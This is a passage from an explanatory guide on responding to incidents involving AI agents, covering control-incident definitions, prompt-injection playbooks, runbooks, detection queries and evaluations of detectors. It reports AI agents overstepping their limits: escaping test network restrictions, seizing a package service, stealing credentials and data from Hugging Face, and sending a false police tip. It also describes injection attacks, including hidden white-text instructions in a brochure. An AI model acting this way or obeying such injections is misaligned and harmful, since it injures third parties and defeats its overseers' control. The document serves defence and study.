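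The lawyers advise keeping not only ordinary logs but also the model itself, intermediate versions from training, the test environment and records of the agent's reasoning. Keeping rejected tool calls is especially sensible, since a blocked attempt may be the first sign of trouble. People should verify the key facts and cross-check them with a model from a different family. Keeping these records may conflict with privacy rules or retention schedules, so the lawyers advise settling that conflict before an incident.

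Responders also notify organisations that weren't the agents' final target. In July, these would have included the company whose storage service the agents used to hold stolen credentials. Its own systems may have been intact, but it had a customer account to secure and logs to save.

The July restart shows why practice 7 matters. OpenAI's responders had blocked the flaw they knew about, but agents escaped through another. Replaying the June activity would have tested the repair but might not have found the second flaw, so the practice also calls for checking the network restrictions and shutdown tools before agents resume work.

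### Instructed and uninstructed actions

The agencies define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" actions by one or more agents that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed it. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The takeover of OpenAI's package service in June already met the definition of a control incident, since nobody had told the agents to attack it.

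A footnote counts actions as instructed if they were caused by prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model, so the data leaks in EchoLeak and the GitHub MCP demonstration fall outside the definition, even though the user wanted neither. They can still be cybersecurity incidents, and *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) discusses revising NIST's general response guide for AI. The July events were both a control incident for OpenAI, whose agents caused them, and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, whose systems were the target.

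Separating the two categories helps responders decide what to fix. They look for the injected text and block its route to the agent after an injection, but examine the task, the agent's permissions and perhaps the model's training after an uninstructed action. At the start they often can't tell which kind of incident they have, especially if the software didn't store what the agent read. The incident record should then list the source of instruction as "unknown" while the team stops the agent and investigates both possibilities.

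Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. Anthropic gave models hacking tasks and told them they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the machines connected to the internet. The operator had asked for an attack, though not on a real company. Messages between agents are also hard to classify, because the definition doesn't specify whether another of the operator's agents can be an "adversarial source".

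An NSA press release (2026) adds to the confusion by describing control incidents as actions "outside of the user's intent", which would include most prompt injections. An organisation reporting incidents to the agencies should follow the definition in the guidance and note any suspected injection separately.

### Whether the guidance helps victims

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* argues that the NIST document serves the laboratories that run agents better than the organisations those agents harm. Its author is a co-founder and the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, and so has a commercial interest in companies monitoring more, but the argument is still worth checking against the document.

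The author is right that the main audience is organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The author also says the practices may apply to organisations that deploy them. Hugging Face was in neither group in this incident. It could benefit if a laboratory followed practice 8 and notified it, but it would need its own procedure for an intrusion by an unknown agent.

The complaint about identity records is partly right. The monitoring layers in practice 3 are the model, its software, the host and the network. They leave out sign-ins, OAuth permissions and API tokens, which are often the only traces an agent leaves at a victim. The document does include credential management in its preparation stage and revocation in its response stage. However, the revocation step applies only to credentials the laboratory controls, and Hugging Face had to replace its own.

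A victim can fill the gap with the inventory and token rules from the Drift case. The alert that finally stopped OpenAI's tests came from identity records, so laboratories also have a strong reason to monitor those records.

### How long detection and notification took

The first three delays below come from dates in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own accounts, and the other three figures come from TechRadar. One of those three concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare's online portal.

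| What happened | What the delay measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | First exposure of credentials to public disclosure by Hugging Face | 5 days |
| The same intrusion | First exposure of credentials to OpenAI recognising its agents | 9 days |
| OpenAI's agents scanned its research network | First alert to stopping the tests | 22 days |
| An OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal | Access to notice to the Australian government | 84 days |
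| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | Sending to detection | 72 days |
| Google's Gemini breached three companies | Breach to confirmation by Google | About four months |

These delays measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The 84 days, for example, could be mostly time before OpenAI knew about the access, which would call for better detection, or mostly time it spent investigating before it told Australia, which would call for a notification deadline.

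For the victim, the effect is the same. If Services Australia had kept its logs for 90 days, it would have had six days left to save them when the notice arrived. With the same retention period, a company that heard from Google after four months would already have lost its logs. Keeping identity and receiving-system logs for at least 180 days would have covered every case in the table, though that may be expensive for detailed network records.

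When a notice arrives, the recipient should suspend log deletion before judging whether the notice is accurate. It can then ask the laboratory for exact times, source addresses, account names and the agent's transcript. It should also search for changes that could outlast the agent's access, such as new accounts, permissions or published files.

### Which events would have raised an alert

The first eight rows list what the published accounts establish. Hugging Face's tools produced signals between 11 and 13 July, but noze doesn't connect them to particular events. The techniques are the nearest matches in ATT&CK and don't imply malicious intent.

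| Event | Log source | Closest technique | Did an alert fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June: agents gain administrator access to the package service | OpenAI's package service | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) | Not until 5 July, after the service failed |
| 27 June: agents scan OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's network monitoring | Network Service Discovery (T1046) | Yes. Staff let the test continue |
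| 8 July: agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service | OpenAI's package service and network logs | Proxy: Internal Proxy (T1090.001) | No known alert |
| 10 July: agents find 14 users' tokens in a public dataset | Agent trace; possibly Hugging Face's download logs | Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | No known alert. Reading a public dataset is normal |
| 11 July: a dataset makes a server reveal credentials | Hugging Face's processing and API logs | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Unclear |
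| 11 and 12 July: agents use stolen credentials to control groups of servers | Hugging Face's identity and server logs | Valid Accounts (T1078) | Unclear. A rule for new administrator activity could have fired |
| 12 and 13 July: agents copy private data and source code | Hugging Face's storage and code logs; network log | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | Unclear. The agents used familiar public services |
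| 19 July: agents misuse internal accounts at OpenAI | OpenAI's cloud identity logs | Valid Accounts: Cloud Accounts (T1078.004) | Yes. OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |
| An agent gains access to the Medicare portal | Services Australia's access logs | Too little published evidence to choose one | No known alert. Notice came after 84 days |

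## Writing the runbook: published playbooks and a worked example

OpenAI's responders received a useful alert in June 2026 and let the test continue. A runbook settles such decisions in advance by naming who decides, on what evidence and by when. Nelson and colleagues organised the 2025 edition of NIST's general response guide around broad functions such as detect, respond and recover, so it describes what an organisation should achieve and leaves the detailed steps to each team. CoSAI and Microsoft have published playbooks that deal directly with prompt injection. Neither playbook is ready to use as it stands, but their gaps help show what a runbook needs.

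### CoSAI's prompt injection playbook

The framework that CoSAI published in October 2025 includes sample playbooks in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The sample for prompt injection works like this:

1. A program scans user prompts, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates.
2. If the scan finds nothing, the workflow ends.
3. If it finds a match, the response depends on the source. For user input, the program suspends the session and asks a person to review the prompts. For web content, it filters or re-ranks the retrieved documents. For the agent's configuration, it takes the agent offline.
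4. The program sends the security team an alert with the trace.
5. It records the incident in a register or the SIEM.

In the EchoLeak attack, this workflow would probably have stopped at step 2. The attacker's email looked like ordinary business correspondence, so a search for known templates would have had little to match. The workflow would have sent no alert and created no incident record. It should also start when an agent does something suspicious, such as emailing a stranger, regardless of what the scan found.

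The playbook has problems even when the scan works. Suppose the scan had recognised the malicious issue in the GitHub MCP demonstration. The playbook has no branch for emails, tool results or memory, so the program would presumably treat the issue as web content and filter it. But the model might already have read the issue, in which case filtering would not protect the current session. No step on the web-content branch stops the agent or checks whether it has published anything.

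The alert and the incident record preserve some evidence because they pass on the trace, but they come after the filtering, and the trace may not contain the original document. Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI asks for forensic copies before containment and for new keys and tokens during recovery. The playbook has neither step, and it never checks whether data left the system. It also lacks the severity criteria, recovery procedure and communication plan that CoSAI wants in every playbook. CoSAI calls it a sample and presumably expects teams to adapt it, but a team in a hurry may well load it unchanged.

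CoSAI's playbook for poisoned memory puts the steps in a better order. Access to the suspicious entries is suspended and analysts receive a snapshot before anyone deletes the entries. A prompt injection runbook should follow the same order.

### Checking the file against CACAO

CoSAI presents its samples alongside CACAO, a standard format for playbooks that different companies' software can share and run. OASIS, the standards body that hosts CoSAI, published *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* in November 2023. The table compares the prompt injection sample with that specification.

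| Feature | CoSAI's sample | CACAO 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Playbook type | `incident-response` | Eight recommended types, including investigation, mitigation and notification |
| Step that chooses a branch | `decision` | Must be `if-condition`, `while-condition` or `switch-condition` |
| Link to the next step | `next_step` | `on_completion`, or `on_success` and `on_failure` |
| Action step | A description of the task | Must include commands and whoever or whatever carries them out |
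| Version of the standard | Missing | Required |

The playbook type departs slightly from the standard, since OASIS recommends its eight types but doesn't require them. The `decision` step is an error because the list of step types is closed, so software that enforces the standard should reject the file. CoSAI's sample for poisoned training data is much closer to the standard, although its action steps don't name who carries them out. OASIS's own first example also omits this.

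CACAO's optional `owner`, `timeout` and `on_failure` fields for each step are worth copying even into a runbook that people follow by hand. With `on_failure`, a scan that crashes can lead to a different next step than a scan that runs properly and finds nothing. The standard's default timeout variable is one minute, so steps that people carry out need their own limits.

CACAO also has an impact score, separate from the incident's severity, for how much a playbook may disrupt the organisation that runs it. A team could use the score to decide what to automate. For example, software could block an unfamiliar domain, but a person would have to shut down an agent that the whole sales department uses. A valid CACAO file can still describe a poor response, such as one that ends when a scan finds nothing.

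### Microsoft's prompt-abuse playbook

Microsoft's March 2026 playbook has five steps: find out which AI tools staff use, monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate and respond, and maintain oversight. It covers both indirect injection and users who type instructions to get around safeguards.

In Microsoft's example, a finance analyst clicks a link to a news article. An attacker has added an instruction after the # sign in the web address, asking for a very negative summary. An unapproved AI summariser copies the whole address into its prompt, and the analyst gets a biased summary.

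This example is useful for investigators because browsers don't send the part of a URL after the # to the website. Neither the news site's log nor an ordinary proxy record of the visit would contain the instruction, so investigators would have to find it in the email with the link or in the summariser's prompt.

No data leaves in the example, so Microsoft gives little advice on working out what an attacker took. It also describes Purview's audit logs as a detailed trail of prompts and document access, although Copilot's audit records leave out the text of prompts. An unapproved summariser from another company might leave no record in Purview. Microsoft is also too optimistic in places in its table of outcomes. It claims hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries" with its controls in place, but the EchoLeak email got past one such control.

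| | CoSAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the response | A match with a known attack template | An unapproved AI tool, activity involving sensitive files, or unusual AI output |
| Evidence | The trace, passed on after containment | Purview audit logs, and Sentinel's links between AI activity, web addresses and files |
| Containment | Suspend the session, filter the document or take the agent offline | Block the tool or change permissions |
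| Technique references | None in the playbook, though the framework lists ATLAS techniques separately | OWASP's 2025 guidance, with no ATLAS or ATT&CK identifiers |
| Time limits | None | None |

Microsoft's playbook is more practical than CoSAI's for a company that already has Microsoft's security products, because it names the product for each step. CoSAI's playbook is better at distinguishing between sources of injection.

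### What NIST plans to change

On 2 November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621 on a workshop it held in May with more than 400 participants. NIST's notice announcing the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update to its incident response guide, SP 800-61, among the areas for future work.

The trade publication MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That division would suit agent incidents. A prompt injection or a stolen token would belong in Part A, and an agent that acts without instructions would belong in Part B. Responders would still need one procedure for the first hour, when they often can't tell which kind of incident they have.

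NIST's plans for SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, are less definite. According to MeriTalk, NIST will examine how logging should change for AI, which could lead to updates or additional resources on telemetry, provenance and forensic evidence. Participants also pointed out that keeping prompts and tool records for investigators conflicts with protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST has set no deadlines, so a team that needs a runbook now must write its own.

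### A runbook for one alert

In this example, an invented company has a proposals agent that searches an internal document store and sends email from its own account. The SIEM holds the agent's trace, the mail log and the identity system's records. A detection rule raises an alert when the agent reads internal documents and then, in the same session, emails a domain that nobody at the company has written to in the past 90 days.

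The runbook uses five queries. The table and field names are invented, so a team would have to replace them with its own.

```
Q1  Everything in the session
    SELECT * FROM agent_trace
    WHERE session_id = :session
    ORDER BY time

Q2  The message, as the mail server recorded it
    SELECT time, message_id, recipients, attachments, status
    FROM mail_log
    WHERE sender = :agent_account
      AND time BETWEEN :sent - 5 min AND :sent + 5 min

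Q3  Actions by the agent's account that match no tool call
    SELECT r.* FROM receiving_logs r
    LEFT JOIN agent_trace t
      ON  t.account = r.account
      AND t.action = r.action
      AND t.resource = r.resource
      AND t.time BETWEEN r.time - 10 sec AND r.time + 10 sec
    WHERE r.account = :agent_account
      AND r.time > :alert - 7 days
      AND t.event_id IS NULL

Q4  Other sessions that read the same content
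    SELECT agent_id, session_id, user, time FROM agent_trace
    WHERE source_id IN (:suspect_ids)
       OR content_hash IN (:suspect_hashes)
       OR content LIKE :distinctive_phrase

Q5  Everything sent to the same domain
    SELECT time, sender, message_id, attachments FROM mail_log
    WHERE recipient_domain = :domain
      AND time > :alert - 90 days
```

Each time limit in the table runs from the alert. The limits are starting points for a company with someone on call at all hours, and drills will show whether they are realistic.

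| Step | Owner and limit | Query | Evidence to save | Technique it may support | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block the domain and check whether the message left | On-call analyst, 5 minutes | Q2 | The alert, message identifier, recipients and time of the block | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086), if the trace has a matching call | Step 2, even if the mail server rejected the message |
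| 2. Copy anything that could disappear | On-call analyst, 15 minutes | Q1 | The trace, the text the agent read, the sent message, memory, settings, tool descriptions and sign-in records | None yet | Step 3 |
| 3. Check that the agent made the call | Identity administrator, 25 minutes | Q3 | Unmatched actions, source addresses and client names | Application Access Token (T1550.001) | Unmatched: stolen credentials. Matched: step 4 |
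| 4. Find out whether the work was legitimate | Agent's owner, 30 minutes | Q1, for the prompt and approvals | The prompt, what any approver saw, and who explained the message | None | Explained and permitted: legitimate work. Otherwise: pause the agent and go to step 5 |
| 5. Read everything the model received before it sent the message | On-call analyst and agent's owner, 90 minutes | Q1 | Any suspicious text, its source and its author | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001); AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | Matching text: injected instructions. None in complete records: uninstructed action. Incomplete records: unknown |
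| 6. Work out what left | Owner of the documents, 2 hours | Q1, Q2 and Q5 | A list of files, and of the people and secrets in them | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001); Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Personal data, customer data or secrets: call the lawyers. Then step 7 |
| 7. Find other agents that read the same text | On-call analyst, 4 hours | Q4 and Q5 | A list of sessions and what each agent did next | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001), where the actions match | Matching actions: start the runbook again for that agent. Otherwise: step 8 |
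| 8. Test and restart | Agent's owner, with the incident lead's approval, no limit | Q3, during the tests | Test results | None | Any failure: keep the agent paused. All passed: restart in stages |

Every branch except the one for legitimate work rejoins the runbook at step 6. In a stolen-token case, responders use step 7 to look for other accounts the thief used, since there may be no malicious text to search for.

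The 30-minute limit in step 4 follows the rule OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face intrusion. If nobody can show by then that the message was legitimate, the owner pauses the agent without further discussion. In CoSAI's example table of responsibilities, an engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander is accountable, and the lawyers are consulted. Reaching a lawyer at night could easily take the full 30 minutes, so it is better to get the lawyers' agreement to the pause while writing the runbook.

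### The four branches

**Injected instructions.** A case belongs here if the agent read instructions to do what it then did. It is strong evidence if the instructions and the action share a recipient or an unusual file name, but a vague resemblance isn't enough. Responders save the text and remove it from its source, such as a mailbox, shared folder or supplier's website. They also replace any passwords or keys in the leaked documents. If the agent has a memory, they compare it with a backup from before the attack, as in the OpenClaw cases.

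**Stolen credentials.** In this case, the mail server has a message that is missing from the agent's trace, and the logs may also show the other signs seen in the Drift thefts. Responders revoke the access and refresh tokens, end open sessions and check that the old token no longer works. Pausing the agent doesn't stop the thief, who may also be able to steal a replacement token unless the team finds the leak.

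**Uninstructed action.** This branch corresponds to what NIST, NSA and CISA call a control incident. According to the National Law Review, their examples include unauthorised communication with outsiders, so this alert could qualify. But an analyst has to rule out an injection first, and should enter "unknown" if the full text of what the model read is unavailable. The team should save the model's version, the system prompt and the settings, then look for an ordinary cause, such as an address book that supplied the wrong contact. Whatever the cause, the company may have lost customer data.

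The activity may be **legitimate work** for the employee's new customer. The agent's owner phones the employee to confirm this, because someone else could be using her mailbox, and checks that the attachments suit the purpose. The analyst then unblocks the domain and records the reason. If this happens often, the team can add confirmed customers to the rule's list of known domains, which is safer than exempting the whole agent.

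An employee could also have asked the agent to send company files to her private address. In that case, the agent did what its user wanted, but the company may not have permitted the transfer. If the prompt itself asks for a suspicious transfer, the analyst should speak to the incident lead before contacting the employee.

### The runbook in use

Suppose the alert arrives at 14:09. The agent has emailed two price lists to a domain nobody recognises. The analyst blocks the domain at 14:13 and has copies of the evidence by 14:24. Q3 finds no unmatched actions, so a stolen token is unlikely. The employee had only asked the agent to compare supplier brochures, and nobody had approved the email. The owner pauses the agent at 14:36.

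The analyst reads the retrieved text and finds an instruction in one brochure, written in white on a white background, for AI systems to send current price lists to the same domain for "verification". The records now contain both the instruction and the matching action, so the analyst can grade the injection as observed.

Q4 then finds the brochure in four other sessions. Three agents only summarised it. The fourth, the purchasing department's agent, saved a note in its memory to verify price lists with that supplier. It hasn't sent anything, so it has raised no alert. If the team had closed the incident after cleaning the first agent, the purchasing agent could have done the same thing the next time someone gave it a price list.

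### Choosing how to contain the agent

Containment actions differ in what they stop and in what they destroy. The next table runs from the least destructive to the most.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves open | What it breaks or destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the destination | More mail to that domain | Other domains and other routes | Almost nothing. A real customer's message may be late |
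| Disable the email tool | All mail that the agent sends with that tool | Its other tools, links in its replies, and a thief with the token | One function of the agent |
| Revoke the token | Use of that token by the agent or a thief | The agent's other credentials, and any session that stays open | Every program that shares the token |
| Pause the agent | Everything the agent does | A thief with the token | Unfinished tasks, and any evidence that exists only in the running program |
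| Clear the memory | Stored instructions that would return later | Instructions in documents, settings and scheduled tasks | The evidence in memory, along with the agent's useful notes |

A team doesn't have to work through these steps in order. If step 3 points to a stolen token, the team should skip ahead and revoke it. If the agent is still copying files, the owner should pause it immediately, preferably by freezing the program or the machine it runs on so that the evidence survives.

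CoSAI's advice to make copies before containment is sound for the last two rows but too strict for the first. The runbook blocks the domain in step 1 and copies the evidence in step 2 because blocking a domain destroys no evidence, and an agent could send dozens of emails while an analyst waits for an export to finish. A company could safely automate the block, which would help if, as NIST's workshop participants worried, automated attacks move too fast for human responders.

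CoSAI also lists resetting memory and purging conversation history as short-term containment for systems with memory. Both are better done after the team has finished its copies and found the source, because the memory may contain the only record of where the instruction came from and can't do any harm while the agent is on hold.

Some agents run partly on other companies' systems. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants doubted whether isolating one computer would contain an agent that uses several connected services. They were interested in cutting the agent's permissions instead. Cutting permissions works best if each agent has its own credential, which TechRadar's author also recommends.

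In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, recommends preparing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. A simple plan for the proposals agent could be that staff send their own emails, and the agent may search documents but not write to anyone. The company should check before an incident whether staff can work that way for a fortnight.

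### Searching for other agents

In step 7, the search should start from when the malicious text first appeared, which may be weeks before the alert. A forwarded email gets a new identifier, and changing one character changes a hash, so Q4 also looks for a distinctive phrase. An attacker who rewords the text for each recipient would defeat searches by identifier, hash and phrase. Q5 helps in that case because the destination may stay the same.

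Agents can also pass text to one another. If one agent summarised the brochure and another read the summary, the second agent's session has no record of the brochure. The analyst should therefore add the first agent's replies, saved files and memory entries to the list of suspect content and run Q4 again, repeating both steps until the search finds nothing new.

Reading the text doesn't mean an agent followed it. If an agent read the brochure and did nothing unusual, responders need to check its memory but may not need to shut it down. Agents whose traces never reach the SIEM are a bigger problem. For those, somebody has to ask the vendor or search the document store's access log.

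### Legal notice

Step 6 can start several legal deadlines. CoSAI lists US rules for critical infrastructure, finance and health, breach laws in all 50 states, and the EU's NIS2, DORA and GDPR, and advises companies to involve a lawyer. As adopted in 2016, the GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. HIPAA allows up to 60 days after discovery to notify affected patients. Customer contracts may set shorter periods. Legislators revise these rules, so the lawyers should keep a dated list in the runbook, and the incident lead should record exactly when the team learned that personal data had leaked. A company doesn't need to know whether an injection or a malfunction caused the breach before it gives notice.

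### Tests before the restart

The team should test the controls around the agent separately from the model. A tester can call the email tool directly and try to send a harmless message to an unapproved domain. If the tool is supposed to block such messages, a single successful send means the repair has failed. The tester also tries the old token, the pause switch and the detection rule, and measures how long the alert takes to reach an analyst. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guidance also calls for checking that monitors and logging work.

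Testing the model gives weaker evidence. The team can give the saved brochure, and then reworded versions of it, to a copy of the agent set up with made-up documents and a fake mail server. As with the Copilot log tests, a series of passes can't rule out occasional failures, and it applies only to the wording tested. The team shouldn't return the agent to work based on these tests alone.

CoSAI recommends a phased restart with extra monitoring and approval from leadership. The proposals agent could first search documents without the email tool, then write drafts for employees to send, and then email existing customers itself, with a person approving any new domain. Approving new domains takes little enough effort to keep as a permanent requirement, and it would have stopped the original email.

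## From stored logs to working alerts

The runbook for the proposals agent starts when an alert arrives. Before that, software has to record what the agent did and send the record to the SIEM, a rule has to test the record, and a person has to see the result. That person then has to act on it. Any of these steps can fail while the others work, and most of the failures look the same as a week without incidents.

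### Five conditions and a test for each

| Condition | One way it fails | A test |
|---|---|---|
| A system produces the event | The software leaves out a detail, as Copilot did with file names | Have the agent do something harmless and distinctive, then look for it in the source system's own log |
| The SIEM collects it | A connector's credential expires and it stops sending records | Compare the number of events at the source and in the SIEM for the same hour |
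| A rule tests it | An update renames a field, and the rule still looks for the old name | Feed the SIEM a copy of the events from a known attack, with new times |
| Someone sees the alert | The alert joins a queue that nobody reads at weekends | Set off a harmless alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long it takes someone to open it |
| Someone acts on it | The responder lets the activity continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June | Run an unannounced drill and time the first containment step |

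If each of the five conditions holds 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, an attack leads to action only 59% of the time. A full drill tests all five together, but if nobody responds, the team still needs the separate tests to find out why.

### Why a tagged technique isn't covered yet

Many security teams display ATT&CK or ATLAS as a grid and colour a technique green when one of their detection rules is tagged with its identifier. But the rule may never have fired, and the log it reads may have stopped arriving months ago.

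A replay provides better evidence. For the proposals agent, a tester could reuse the test copy from the restart checks, give it the malicious brochure, and see whether the alert reaches an analyst. If the model ignores the brochure, the rule has nothing to detect and goes untested. The tester can avoid this by having a script make the tool calls a hijacked agent would make. Feeding old events into the SIEM is quicker but doesn't test the first two conditions.

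One successful replay doesn't show that a rule detects every form of a technique. The dashboard would show Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) in green, but the proposals agent's rule checks only for data sent by email, so it would miss a replay in which the agent put the data in a shared document.

Detection rates can differ widely between versions of an attack, which a single green square on a coverage map would hide. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested a detector on agent sessions in which attackers had altered the inputs to tools, the results, or both. In one test run, it caught 87% of the sessions with both kinds of change but only 37% of those with altered inputs alone.

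It is more useful to record each variant separately, with the date of the last replay, whether the rule fired, and how long the alert took to reach a person. The team should repeat the replay after any change to the agent's software, its tools or the SIEM connector. Since OpenTelemetry's format for agent traces is still changing, a routine update could easily rename a field that a rule depends on.

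### The false-alarm arithmetic

A rule can pass every replay and still be useless if it fires on too much ordinary work. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs and attackers hijack 20 of them. The table compares a broad rule that looks for one suspicious event with a sequence rule like the three-step one for coding agents. All the rates are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

| | Broad rule | Sequence rule |
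|---|---|---|
| Share of hijacked runs it catches | 90% | 70% |
| Share of ordinary runs it flags | 1% | 0.01% |
| True alerts | 18 | 14 |
| False alerts | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Chance that an alert is real | About 1 in 560 | About 1 in 8 |
| Analysts' time, at ten minutes an alert | About 1,670 hours | 19 hours |

The broad rule catches four more attacks but produces about 9,900 more false alerts. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, because analysts who have closed 500 false alerts in a row are unlikely to read the next one carefully.

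The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is:

```
share real = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 - h) × f)

h = share of runs that attackers hijack
c = share of hijacked runs the rule catches
f = share of ordinary runs the rule flags
```

When hijacks are rare, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the catch rate c. Raising the broad rule's catch rate from 90% to 100% would add two true alerts, while halving its false-alarm rate would remove 5,000 false ones.

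A team can measure f by running a new rule silently on last month's logs and counting the alerts. To show with 95% confidence that a rule flags no more than 0.01% of ordinary runs, the team would need about 30,000 ordinary runs with no false alarms. The catch rate has to come from replayed attacks, and a small set gives only a rough figure. If a rule catches 14 of 20 independent replays, its true catch rate for such attacks could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

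### Anthropic's map of 832 banned accounts

Evidence about attackers who use AI also points to the limits of single-technique alerts. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised each account's activity, and matched the behaviour in the summaries to version 18 of ATT&CK. They recorded 13,873 observed actions, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics.

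The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to skill or danger. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and Anthropic's risk score was only 0.27. The actor behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 had the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors. Guru and colleagues say this actor stood out for getting an AI agent to carry out many stages of the attack in succession, and ATT&CK has no identifier for that.

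These accounts belonged to people using Claude to attack others, so the study isn't evidence about how often attackers hijack a company's agents or what a hijack looks like in a trace. It covers only users banned by one company, Anthropic, which also designed the risk score. It also relies on what attackers asked Claude to do, much of which a victim would never see.

The number of different technique tags is a poor way to rank incidents, because a beginner can now set off as many single-technique alerts as an expert. An alert that lists several actions by the same account, in order and with their times, gives an analyst a better idea of how far the attack has got. The time between steps may also help, since an agent can move from one stage to the next faster than a person can type.

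### How common injections are on the web

The 20 hijacked runs in the example are a guess, and measurements of the public web can't replace it. Google searched for typical injection phrases in several monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages at a time. Its Gemini model classified the matches, and then people checked the results. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google's report gives only this relative increase, not the total number of injections.

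Most matches from Google's simple phrase search were harmless, often articles that explain prompt injection. Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests for AI agents to stay away. A small number were aimed at stealing data, and these were crude. The archive Google searched leaves out most social media, and a phrase search misses unusual wording, so the search could have missed more capable attackers.

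*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, according to trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026). About half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a web server sends with a page and that readers don't normally see. An agent is exposed to these only if its software passes the headers to the model. The search used known phrases, so the count is a minimum.

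Neither study measured how many agents read these pages and obeyed them, so a company has to estimate its own hijack rate, and it should work out its alert numbers for several possible rates. If attackers hijacked 200 of the million runs instead of 20, more than half of the sequence rule's alerts would be real.

### Detectors that read agent traces

The assumed 1% false-alarm rate is optimistic for current detectors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and calculates what happens when attacks are rarer.

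One of their detectors was a simple statistical model that used tool names and features such as session length. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random attacked session higher than a random ordinary one, was 0.879. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. With attacks in 2% of sessions, the detector would raise 12 false alerts for every true one. At the rate in the example above, 20 attacked sessions in a million, it would raise about 15 true alerts and 192,000 false ones.

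The false alarm rate depends heavily on what counts as ordinary work. The sessions came from *AgentDrift* (2026), a synthetic dataset that includes some legitimate tasks that look suspicious, such as a colleague asking the agent to send a report to the company's own audit address. The detector flagged 12% of the plain sessions and 39% of the suspicious-looking ones. A company whose agents often pay invoices or reset passwords should therefore expect more false alarms than one whose agents only summarise news.

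Detectors also did badly on unfamiliar data. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, another benchmark for attacks on agents. None did better than guessing. When detectors were trained and tested on AgentDojo, the best had an AUROC of 0.996, but it had largely learned to recognise the benchmark's own attack text. Five fixed phrases appeared in nearly all the compromised sessions and in none of the ordinary ones.

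New tools caused a similar problem. When the researchers hid every tool name from a detector that analyzes the order of tool calls, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Teams that buy such a detector should retest it whenever their agents get new tools.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, worked better across datasets. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and has it judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The monitor doesn't read tool results, so the attacker's text can't reach it directly. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, it flagged 3.8% of ordinary sessions in AgentDojo and 31.3% in AgentDrift, where over a quarter of the ordinary sessions were designed to look suspicious. The 3.8% figure comes from only 392 sessions, and Meta had already evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo.

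### Detectors that read web pages and documents

Other detectors look for injected text before the agent acts on it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors on pairs of web pages that differed only in whether they contained an injection. Most of the injections came from real websites. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, an AI search company, and one of the detectors, BrowseSafe-Guard, is their own.

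The next table compares results from the two types of detector. The catch rates for web pages follow from the accuracy and false-positive rates that Chen and colleagues published.

| Source | Test data | Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues | AgentDrift sessions | Statistical model | 77.1% | 19.2% |
| Abbasi and colleagues | AgentDrift sessions | AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% |
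| Abbasi and colleagues | AgentDojo sessions | AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% |
| Zavrak | RAS-Eval sessions | Decision trees that use tool inputs and results | 92.7% | 7.1% |
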